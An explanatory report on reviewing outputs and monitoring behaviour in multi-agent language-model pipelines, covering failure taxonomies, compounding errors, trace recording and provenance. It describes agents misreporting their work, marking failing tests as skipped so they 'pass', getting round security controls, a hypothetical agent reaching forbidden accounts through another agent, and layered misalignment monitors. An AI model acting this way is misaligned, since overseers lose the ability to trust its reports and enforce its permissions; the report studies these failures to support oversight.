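# Reviewing outputs and monitoring behaviour in multi-agent and semi-autonomous machine-learning pipelines

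## The parts of a pipeline and the two jobs of review and monitoring

A pipeline is a process in which the output of one model, agent or person becomes the input of the next. Companies now build pipelines out of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, one model pulls facts out of documents, another does the calculations, a third writes up the result, and a person signs off on it. Checking a pipeline is harder than checking a single model because each part works from the previous part's output, so a mistake made at the first stage can reach the last one as an ordinary input.

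People who run pipelines check them in two ways, and a pipeline can pass one check but fail the other. Output review means checking whether an intermediate or final result is right and fit for use. Behaviour monitoring means watching what the components do during and across runs, whether or not the final result looks right.

### Models, agents and handoffs

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it plans, acts through tools (a web search, a database query, a command on a computer), observes the result and repeats. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government,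 counts a system as an agent only if it runs in such a loop. The report uses "planning" as shorthand for outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them, without implying human-like thought.

Developers can build approval checkpoints into the harness for oversight, and the number of checkpoints largely determines how independently the agent acts. Developers can also run many copies of the same design. Each copy has its own context, which is the text it currently has to work from, and behaves as a separate agent.

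An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. A handoff is the point at which one component passes work or information to another. It may be a free-text message, a form with fixed fields or a file in a shared folder, which is easier to overlook. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was nothing to find.

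A trace is the ordered record of a run: inputs, outputs, tool calls and handoffs. A single agent produces one log, but with several agents, someone has to join their separate logs and the messages between them. Traces also grow quickly, to a size that few people will read from end to end. *Soei* (2026), a study of 45 real sessions with coding agents, counted 102,233 raw records, an average of more than 2,000 a session, and 42% of the sessions ran for over 24 hours.

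### A report pipeline and one wrong figure

A pipeline that produces short reports on companies' annual results might have four stages. The first three are agents. The researcher copies figures from each company's filing into a table, the analyst uses the table to compute the changes from the year before, and the writer turns the table and the changes into a draft. The fourth is a reviewer, either a person or a model, who reads the draft alongside the table, but without seeing the filings, and approves it or sends it back.

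Suppose a company's filing gives revenue of $420 million, up 5% from $400 million. A few lines down, it gives total income of $460 million, which includes the sale of a building. The researcher copies 460 into the revenue column, where it looks plausible for a company of this size. The analyst divides correctly and gets a rise of 15%. The writer makes that rise the headline, as it would if the figure were correct. The reviewer confirms that the headline matches the table, finds the arithmetic sound and approves the report. Readers are therefore told that revenue grew by 15%, three times the true rate.

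The researcher made the only mistake, and no one else in the pipeline had the filing. Everyone after the researcher worked accurately from the table. Reading the draft more carefully would not have helped the reviewer, because the draft and the table agree. How often a check would catch the error depends on where the check is in the pipeline and what the checker can open. Correcting the error also takes more work later in the chain. At the first handoff, only one cell needs changing. After approval, the percentage and the headline need changing too, and anyone who has already acted on the report needs to be told.

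### Right output, wrong conduct

Catching the wrong figure is the job of output review. No agent accessed anything it should not have, so a monitor checking for forbidden actions would have found none.

Conversely, the same pipeline can produce a correct report even when an agent has bypassed its permissions. Suppose the filing is a poor scan that the researcher cannot read. The researcher has no permission to open the company's confidential accounts, so it asks the organisation's finance agent, which does, for the revenue figure. The finance agent treats the request as legitimate and replies with $420 million. The table and the report are now correct, and a reviewer who could make out the figures in the filing would approve every line, even though the researcher got the figure from accounts it was not allowed to access.

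Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, and it long predates language models. Reid and colleagues consider agents especially prone to it because developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever sends them an instruction. A reviewer could not detect the episode from the finished report, but a person or program checking the trace could find it if the trace covers both agents.

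The two jobs overlap. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and strategies. A monitor that compared the researcher's table with the page it had opened might well catch the 460. But teams tend to use separate tools for the two jobs. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) observes that researchers mostly evaluate coding agents by what they produce, for instance the share of software issues they resolve or how often developers accept their changes. Commercial tracing tools record what happened during a run, but by default they do not link it to what became of the work. *Soei* proposes one remedy, a verification layer that separates an agent's claim to have finished a task from proof that it did.

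### Who acts, and when someone can still step in

What a reviewer can do about either kind of failure depends on who acts. In decision support, a model advises and a person decides. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems, drawing on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 deployed systems, conducted between April and November 2025. In one, an agent recommends how to keep services running, and engineers carry out its recommendations. In another, the agent can read the production systems but not change them, and writes bug reports for engineers. Nothing happens until a person acts, so the person can step in every time. They see the recommendation and any reasons or sources given with it, but have to read the trace to see how the agent reached it.

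A semi-autonomous system takes most steps without a person, but a person approves or reviews some of them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. Each time the system stops for review, the reviewer sees a proposed action or an interim result and can refuse it, but the steps since the last stop have already happened. The placement of stops therefore matters, since reviewing an email is far more useful just before it is sent than just after. Some teams choose which responses people review by having a model judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, score its confidence in each response. Experts then review the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest. Human approval only works if people pay attention, and Reid and colleagues warn that they may stop doing so when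 requests come too often.

In autonomous work under supervision, the pipeline runs without pausing for a person at any step. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that language models are now commonly used as monitors. They read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, with the aim of blocking a harmful action before it takes effect. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered version for the company's internal use. Probes that read signals inside the model come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. People in this arrangement see what the monitors escalate to them. They can step in during a run only if the alert arrives in time or the monitor can hold an action until they respond.

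The report pipeline could run in any of these ways. As laid out above, with a person as reviewer, it is semi-autonomous.

| Arrangement | Who does what | What the human reviewer sees | Last chance to stop the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The agents supply a draft; an editor decides what to write and publish | The draft and the table, plus the filing if the editor looks it up | Any time before the editor publishes |
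| Semi-autonomous work with approvals | The agents do everything up to publication, then pause | The draft and the table | The pause before publication |
| Autonomous work under supervision | The agents research, write and publish; a monitor reads the trace | Alerts, with the trace behind them | Before publication if the monitor can hold the report; otherwise a correction afterwards |

### What organisations run in 2026

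Reid and colleagues describe what the Gradient Institute found, as of mid-2026, when it consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Most of these organisations had several agents, but few had connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding, where commercial products already had an orchestrator that started worker agents and gave them parts of a task to do in parallel. Employees used coding assistants, research agents and scheduling assistants, mainly where a person could review the output or a program could test it. Even agents that are not deliberately connected may interact by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

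Organisations gave customer-facing agents much less freedom to act. These agents convert submitted documents into structured records, or answer queries by following a handbook. In some systems, a router agent picks a specialist agent and hands it the query, so often only one agent is active at a time. Reid and colleagues see little risk of misunderstanding in this setup, because the router passes on the whole original context. The report pipeline has the same discrete handoffs but lacks that protection, because only the first stage receives the filing.

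The 2026 report found no organisation that had yet deliberately connected agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Products for this now exist, and the report names one from the software company ServiceNow. A year earlier, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, saw a case for such links. In their example of a new employee, a personnel agent would deal directly with the agents that set up computer access and payroll. The 2026 finding is based on conversations rather than a count, but it fits the older interviews by Pan and colleagues, in which 16 of 20 systems followed a sequence of tasks that people had defined in advance.

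Some coding agents can now decide during a run whether to start sub-agents, how many to start, and what to use them for. In a paper from autumn 2026, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues tested three such agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, on 354 tasks with the feature on and off. Turning it on increased the number of tokens used (the word fragments by which providers charge) by a factor of 1.41 to 3.31. The change in the share of tasks solved ranged from a loss of 11.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.3, with the benefits concentrated in long tasks.

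One of their runs shows what an orchestrator does. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. It wrote the shared code first and then, after 17.5 minutes, assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds. The main agent waited for the whole batch, assuming a sub-agent could take up to two hours. Only two reported back before the deadline cut off the other 18, and the main agent never reached its planned integration and final tests. The resulting program built without errors, so a build check alone would not have revealed that it lacked some commands and passed only 92 of 440 tests.

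These are benchmark runs and do not show how many developers use such teams. There are also signs of restraint. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, advises developers to use a single agent until they can identify an exploration phase that clearly benefits from parallel work. It found that production systems mostly run their sub-agents inside the same program as the main agent, and that only Gemini CLI had adopted A2A, a protocol for agents to communicate as peers. Outside coding, Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that Adobe, Salesforce and two other large companies have moved towards fewer, more targeted deployments. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) followed one persistent agent that served several teams at a large technology company, and found that people were still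 negotiating how it should fit the unwritten rules of their work.

How much of this work goes ahead without approval is also changing. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes go live without human review, and another 24% were building towards it. But 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Respondents chose to take part, and the two months drew on different people, so the increase is weak evidence about companies in general. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents or other language-model features before release, 61% said that at least one had passed the tests and then, within the previous year, caused a failure that customers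 saw.

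## How a pipeline fails when each part seems to work

A component that gets 98% of its work right looks reliable when a team tests it alone. If twenty such components run in sequence, about one run in three goes wrong. Chaining also causes failures that no test of a single component would find, such as an agent not passing on information that the next agent needs. To place checks sensibly, a team first needs a list of the failures its own pipeline is likely to have.

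### How small error rates add up

Suppose a run has 20 steps and each step goes right 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently and one wrong step spoils the result, the chance of a correct run is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 35 steps, it falls just below half.

Now add a check after every step that catches half of the errors and gets them corrected. Only 1% of steps now pass on an error, and 0.99²⁰ is about 82%. More generally, for a chain of n steps:

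chance of a correct run = [1 − (1 − p) × e]ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a step goes right, and e is the escape rate, the share of errors reaching a check that it misses. For 95% of 20-step runs to come out right, no more than about 0.26% of steps can pass on an error, so each check would have to catch about 87% of the errors that reach it.

Real runs depart from independence in both directions. One reason is that all the steps in a run share a task, and some tasks are harder than others. If all steps are correct on half of the tasks and 96% are correct on the other half, the average is still 98%. But 72% of runs are now correct instead of 67%, and failed runs contain more errors on average.

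Errors also cause further errors. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which an agent early on took an action that did not match its reasoning, then strayed from the task specification and eventually lost track of the task. A component's 98% success rate on clean inputs is weak evidence of how it will perform on the output of such a run.

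The 82% also depends on the checks being independent. If the agents doing the work and the agents checking it share blind spots, they can agree on a wrong answer (false consensus), and the true figure will be lower. The formula is still useful for a first estimate of how long a chain can get before it needs checks, but deciding where to put the checks requires measuring how errors spread.

### Fourteen ways for a run to fail

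*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a catalogue of failures called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces of agent teams doing programming and mathematics, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. Each expert spent over 20 hours on the traces. They started without a list of expected failures and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces.

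Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, though it comes from a few traces labelled by people who had helped write the definitions.

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label the full set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.77, and it found 77% of the failures they had marked. The shares below are therefore based largely on a model's labels. Each is a share of all recorded failures, and one run can contain several failures.

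| Group | Failure modes and their shares | Example in the report pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); ignoring task requirements (11.8%); losing earlier context (2.8%); stepping outside the assigned role (1.5%) | The task specifies dollars and the writer reports in euros |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); guessing instead of asking (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) | The researcher sees that total income includes the sale of a building and leaves this out of the table |
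| Verification (23.5%) | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); ending too early (6.2%) | The reviewer approves a draft that matches the table, and nobody has compared the table with the filing |

Several of these failures occur between components that each do something reasonable. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone app had the app's required username format but did not pass it on to the supervising agent. The supervisor did not ask for it, and one login after another failed. Standard message formats would not have helped much, because the necessary information was missing from the message. Cemri and colleagues doubt that better communication protocols alone will fix such failures, since agents also have to work out what information other agents need.

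Verification failures make up a little under a quarter of the total. Many of the checking agents only confirmed that code compiled or that no "TODO" comments remained, even when their prompts asked for a thorough check. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, produced a chess program that compiled and passed the review phases but was unusable because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

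When Cemri and colleagues redesigned ChatDev's checking, it succeeded on 13 of 32 programming tasks, up from 8 (40.6%, up from 25.0%). The paper's main text credits an added step that checks the result against the overall goal. An appendix describes a larger change, in which work goes back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirms that it satisfies every review. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra rounds of revision. Without this change, improving the agents' prompts and role descriptions raised the total to 11 tasks. The numbers are small, but they suggest that checking the result against the original request can find errors that checking the code misses.

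The mix of failures also depends on how a team builds its pipeline. When both frameworks used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev had fewer verification failures because it has separate testing and review phases. Someone planning checks will get more use from the 14 modes as a checklist than from the percentages as a forecast.

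### What changed with newer models

The models in that study, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Sebin and colleagues applied the same catalogue to 310 traces from early 2026. The traces came from an agent run with three different models on ITBench, a benchmark for IT operations. The agent had to find the causes of faults in cloud systems by reading logs and querying metrics.

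| Model | Mean recall (share of the correct findings that it reported) | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The weaker models failed in several ways at once. GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of its runs, and so lost track of the alerts it was supposed to investigate. Kimi K2 often identified the right next step and then ran a different command. In some runs, it abandoned the incident after a minor tool error to debug its own scripts. Gemini 3 Flash never lost its history and usually had one main problem, declaring success without confirming it.

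Sebin and colleagues consider isolated failures of this kind easier to diagnose and fix. But these failures may be harder to notice because the rest of the run looks coherent. As models improve, probably fewer runs will collapse visibly and a larger proportion of failures will look like successes.

The article names incorrect verification as the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but later lists it among the problems from which a run can recover. Both can be true, since a bad check does no damage in a run that contains no error for it to miss. Cemri and colleagues similarly found flawed checks in many successful runs. Successful runs are therefore weak evidence that a pipeline's checks work.

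### Finished tasks, broken expectations

MAST counts a run as failed when it misses the goal of the task, but people who give work to an agent also care how it does the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covers cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way that departed from what its user expected, whether or not it finished. It excludes cases in which the agent simply lacked the ability. The report pipeline's correct revenue figure would count as such a departure, because it came from accounts that the researcher had no permission to open.

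Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up most of their 23 categories of failure by reading posts themselves, and added six after a language model suggested candidates from larger samples. A language model then searched the posts and sorted the failures into these categories, finding 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a test against human labels, about 95% of the categories the model reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the cases.

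The largest group, 29% of the failures, concerns the use of time and money. The most common complaint in it is that agents keep running without making progress. In another 27%, the agent failed to follow instructions or an agreed plan. One user described approving a plan and then watching the agent quietly do something else. In 17% of cases the agent gave a false account of its work or its surroundings, for example by reporting changes to 15 files when it had not updated one of them. In 16% it overstepped boundaries. In 2% it satisfied a check but defeated the check's purpose, for example by marking failing tests to be skipped so that they would "pass".

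These figures measure what people post about, which a survey by the same researchers suggests is a poor guide to what people experience. In July and August 2026, 73 frequent users of agents each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit. It also didn't match the failures users recalled before reading the scenarios. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery, 13 said they had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure. Only about half of the 73 could describe a specific failure before they saw the scenarios.

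A team that builds its list of likely failures from complaints and recollections will therefore miss some common ones. Going through concrete examples of each category, as the survey did, would help the team remember more of them.

The users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Across the 23 categories, severity and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61. Users rated getting around a security control, acting without asking and giving sub-agents too much power as both serious and hard to spot. These ratings are opinions, and part of the pattern may come from unfamiliarity, since Mittal and colleagues found that people who had lived through a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. The pattern is still worth taking seriously because users can see flattery in the agent's reply but have to open the trace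 to see a disabled security control.

### How a shared record drifts from the facts

The errors described so far mostly passed from one step to the next within a run. Agents that keep notes or share files can also carry an error into many later runs. In the AI Village, this kept agents searching for a 93-person contact list that o3 had invented.

Each agent in the Village has a memory file, which Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. The next session begins with that summary in the prompt. The summaries tend to keep conclusions but drop the doubts and circumstances attached to them. An agent that notices a discrepancy during a session can check its log of actions, but after a few rounds of summarising,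 a guess looks the same as a verified fact.

AI Digest, which runs the Village, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that o3 made things up more often than the other agents, which tended to take statements at face value and write them into their memories. Four memories then agreed about the list, which looked like corroboration, although all four came from one invention. In a related case, the agents falsely remembered receiving responses to sign-up forms. *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, AI Digest's timeline of the project, reproduces an organiser's message telling them that the responses had never existed. He thought that one agent had hallucinated the responses and that all the agents had then recorded them.

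Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the contact list from its own mailbox, but produced a list of the agents themselves and the help desk. From then on, a check only for whether a contact list existed would have passed. According to AI Village's review of 2025, the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time.

A record can also become less accurate gradually. During a project on poverty, the Village's agents offered charities a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International replied with a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, then noted in memory that all future outreach should cite it. Kozobarich recounts that by the end of the campaign, the agents were claiming that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

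The Village is a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. It has one copy of each model, with one history, and its organisers warn against generalising from it. They also report that agents from late 2025 did much better, and that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. Problems with records were not limited to o3, however. In a later game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted a message in the group chat and then denied doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped log, which was correct, but by the end of the day the group had come to doubt it.

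A company's pipeline can drift in the same way, though less dramatically. Suppose the researcher is unsure which line of a filing counts as revenue, picks total income, and saves a note in a shared file that this company "reports revenue as total income". The pipeline will repeat the mistake every later quarter, and the reports will agree with one another. A list of likely failures should therefore cover every file, memory and message channel where one agent writes something that another later reads.

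### Fixing one part can make the whole worse

Engineers met many of these problems before language models could act as agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described problems they had seen in machine-learning systems at Google. One was entanglement, which they summarised as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" because changing one of a model's inputs can change how the model uses all the others.

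The same paper warns about correction cascades. When a model almost does what a team needs, the team may train a second model to correct its output, and perhaps a third to correct the second. Each correction depends on the errors of the model before it, so improving the first model can make the system less accurate, because the later models keep correcting errors that no longer occur. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists entanglement and correction cascades among the problems that build up in AI systems.

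In the report pipeline, a correction cascade might start with a researcher that copies figures in thousands when the table should be in millions. Someone adds a line to the analyst's prompt telling it to divide by 1,000. Months later the provider updates the researcher's model, which now converts the figures correctly, so a test of the researcher alone would show an improvement. But the analyst still divides by 1,000, and revenue of $420 million becomes $0.42 million.

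Sculley and colleagues also describe undeclared consumers, which are systems that read a model's output from a file or log without the knowledge of the model's maintainers. The maintainers therefore cannot foresee what a change to the model will break. An agent that can search shared folders can become an undeclared consumer without any engineer connecting it to the model's output.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how repairing one component affects a whole system. The system captioned images in three stages. A detector listed the objects and activities in the picture, a language model turned those words into 500 candidate captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one stage at a time, fed the corrections back into the system, and had workers rate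 the resulting captions for 1,000 images.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's activities | 57.1% |
| The detector's objects | 69.1% |
| The detector's objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the lists more accurate but did not improve the captions, and may have made them slightly worse. The language model could not always form a sensible sentence from the corrected words. In one example, the picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. The caption got worse after workers removed the computer, because the language model assigned a teddy bear in glasses such a low probability that it described a person instead.

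The system's designers had expected the biggest gains to come from fixing the detector, but they came from fixing the reranker. The reranker repairs had an advantage because workers chose the final caption directly, but they could not help with the 19% of images for which most workers found no good caption among the top ten. Nushi and colleagues conclude that errors can grow or shrink as they pass through a system, so that a component's own error rate does not show how much fixing it would help. A team needs to retest the whole pipeline after changing any component.

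### Whether one agent could do the same work

If handoffs cause so much trouble, a team might do better with a single agent. Two comparisons from 2026 support this in many cases, but they also show where several agents still help.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six multi-agent workflows, all using GPT-4.1 and the same tool interfaces. Each was run three times on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. The single agent got 76.65% right. One workflow, EvoAgent, got 79.70% right and used 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent. The other five scored between 67.89% and 74.94%, and one, ChatEval, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent.

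The averages hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval scored 85% on a test of following detailed instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent, but only 4% on competition mathematics, where the single agent scored 49%. On GAIA, a benchmark that involves web searches and files, another workflow, Jarvis, came first with 46.67%. The single agent scored 37.58%, and EvoAgent scored slightly less than that. Fu and colleagues ran GAIA only once, so the smaller gaps there mean little.

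They also compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 school-level mathematics problems in ChatEval. The later agents corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 right answers to wrong ones, so more discussion made the result worse. A team that looked only at final answers would not have known that the pipeline had already found those 36 right answers.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) keeps the workflow but gives every role to one agent. The agent plays the roles in turn within a single conversation, following the same order and rules as the team. In theory, the two arrangements produce the same distribution of results if all the agents in the team use the same model, each can see the whole history, and the tools behave predictably. The single conversation needs less computation because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the shared text.

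In practice, with GPT-4o mini, workflows designed by the paper's own method, OneFlow, scored within a point of the team version on six benchmarks. Workflows from an older method, AFlow, lost more in some cases. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, their score fell from 72.1 to 68.4, while the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. The result applies to teams that share one model. The paper reports that one automatically designed mix of two models did no better overall than the best single-model workflows, but predicts that a well-designed mix could.

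These studies used older and mostly small models on benchmark problems, so the exact gaps will have changed. In a few trials with open-ended goals, the organisers of the AI Village similarly found that a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. On this evidence, a team should try the single-agent version first and add agents when it can measure a benefit, such as gains from parallel work on long coding tasks.

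Moving to one agent leaves fewer likely failures, but some remain. The IT operations traces came from an agent working alone with its tools, and it still repeated steps, lost its history and approved its own wrong answers. A figure copied wrongly at the second step is still in the agent's context at the twentieth. Combining roles also combines their permissions. In the report pipeline, one agent doing the work of both the researcher and the finance agent would need access to the confidential accounts, and only an instruction in its prompt would keep the two roles separate.

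## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

When a run fails, someone has to work out what information each component had when it acted. In the report pipeline, the draft shows a 15% rise and the table shows revenue of 460, but only a record of the researcher's step can show that the filing also listed 420. Running the pipeline again is a poor substitute for that record, because a language model may act differently on the same input. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) treats this as a basic difficulty for anyone investigating an agent. Teams therefore have to save the information they need during the run.

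### What to record at each step

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 380 runs of three agent systems, 220 of which failed. Other teams could copy the format they used. Each trace begins with the task, the system's design, and its configuration (the list of agents with their prompts and tools). For each step, it then gives a step number, the agent's name and identifier, the complete input, the output, and any tool calls with their arguments, results and status. Software between the agents and the model provider copied every request and response, so the record did not depend on the agents' own accounts of their work.

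A pipeline in daily use needs a few more fields, including the exact model version and the person or body the agent acts for. A record of the researcher's handoff to the analyst might look like this:

| Field | Sample value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 2291, step 7, started by step 1 | Putting steps in order and tying them to one run |
| Time | 09:14:02 to 09:14:31 UTC | Matching the step with other systems' logs |
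| Sender | Researcher, instance r-58 | Telling this copy from others of the same design |
| Acting for | Priya Nair, company reports desk | Finding who is answerable for the agent |
| Model and configuration | Model name with dated version; prompt version 14 | Checking whether failures began after a change |
| Input | Task instruction; text of pages 40–42 of the filing | Seeing which figures the researcher had |
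| Tool calls | Open filing, pages 40–42: succeeded, full result saved | Separating a bad source from a bad reading |
| Output | Revenue 460; previous year 400; unit $ million | Seeing what the researcher passed on |
| Recipient | Analyst, instance a-17 | Finding who used the figure |
| Received | Same table, same checksum | Checking that nothing changed on the way |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents change. With this record, an investigator can see that the tool worked, that page 41 gave both 420 and 460, and that the table arrived intact. The error therefore arose when the researcher chose the figure. If the saved text had contained only 460, the investigator would instead check the software that converted the filing to text.

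The input field has to hold the text itself rather than a link, because the linked content may later change. Reid and colleagues mention a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that let anyone edit existing posts without logging in. A post could therefore change after an agent had read it and a person had vetted it.

Reid and colleagues also recommend recording what the receiving agent inferred from a message. If the analyst had written "revenue here means sales, excluding one-off gains", someone could have checked that against the filing. Such a statement comes from the model itself and may not match how it used the figure, so it is better treated as a lead than as proof.

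The sender's identifier has to distinguish individual instances. Twenty sub-agents built from one design may all be named "researcher", and a record with only that name would not show which one made a mistake. For the "acting for" field, Reid and colleagues recommend linking each identifier to a named owner and managing agents in the same identity and access system the organisation uses for staff.

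### Traces for parallel sub-agents

A list of steps in time order is enough for a simple chain. If an orchestrator starts several sub-agents at once, their steps interleave, and the list no longer shows which steps belong together. Tracing tools handle this with spans. A span is the record of one operation, with its start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that started it. Following those identifiers produces a tree:

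```
Run 2291
  Orchestrator o-4
    Researcher r-58 (company A)
      Model call
      Open filing
      Model call
    Researcher r-59 (company B)
      Model call
      Open filing
    Analyst a-17
      Model call
```

The open-source assistant OpenClaw keeps links of this kind. Gruber and Hilgert found that the main agent's transcript includes the call that started a sub-agent, along with the sub-agent's task and session identifier. But in the sub-agent's own transcript, the main agent's instructions have the role "user", the same label as a person's messages. An investigator who opened only that file could conclude that a person had given the instructions.

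Companies already trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for trace data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* extend those formats to model calls, agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. They give shared names to operations such as invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool, so one program can read traces from several frameworks.

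These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions or renamed fields in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, and workflows were added only in 1.41. An earlier design logged each message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and by 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. A team can reasonably adopt them now if it records the version with each trace and expects to rename fields later.

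The default settings matter more than the names because, as Greptime notes, tools that follow the conventions capture message content only if someone turns that on. A team that keeps the defaults may get a tree of timings and token counts with none of the text that the agents read or wrote.

A team whose framework does not support the conventions can start by recording less. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2026) logged the same six kinds of event in applications built on two different frameworks: the start and end of the application, the start and end of each agent's work, each model call and each tool use.

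### Where a piece of information came from

The tree above shows which operation started which, but not whose work each agent used. The orchestrator started both the researcher and the analyst, so the tree doesn't connect the analyst to the researcher's table. Provenance, the history of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it, records that connection.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, represent a run as a graph. Some nodes are things with content, such as a filing, a table or a message, and others are events, such as a tool call. Links between them record, for example, that a model call used the filing and generated the table. The survey distinguishes three origins for a link:

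- **Instrumented:** the software running the agents logged it. The researcher opened page 41 and then produced the table.
- **Declared:** the agent reported it. The researcher wrote "source: page 41" beside the figure.
- **Inferred:** a person or model judged it afterwards. A reviewer decided that page 41 does not support 460 as revenue.

Declared links are the weakest. The researcher's citation is accurate in the sense that page 41 contains the number 460, and a program that only searched for the number would accept it. Instrumented links reliably show what happened but not whether it affected the result. To establish that the headline depended on the 460, someone would have to change the figure and rerun the later steps, or trace the calculation. Wang and colleagues also separate influence from support, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. The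 AI Village's invented contact list caused actions in this way for four days.

The same idea applies to shared files that outlast a run. Reid and colleagues suggest tagging each file with its creator and the evidence behind it, and telling agents to give more weight to verified files. The empty contact list would then have carried a label such as "created by Claude Sonnet, no source". The software, rather than the agent, should write as much of the label as it can, because an agent that treats a file as genuine is likely to label it as genuine.

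A label is useful only if it stays with the information when that information is copied. If the researcher reads a colleague's unverified note and summarises it in a new file, the new file needs a link back to the note. The general method, which security engineers call taint tracing, is to tag data on entry and pass the tags on at every stage. In a long pipeline, many outputs will carry many tags, so a team may want to trace only a few distinctions, such as whether a person has verified the source.

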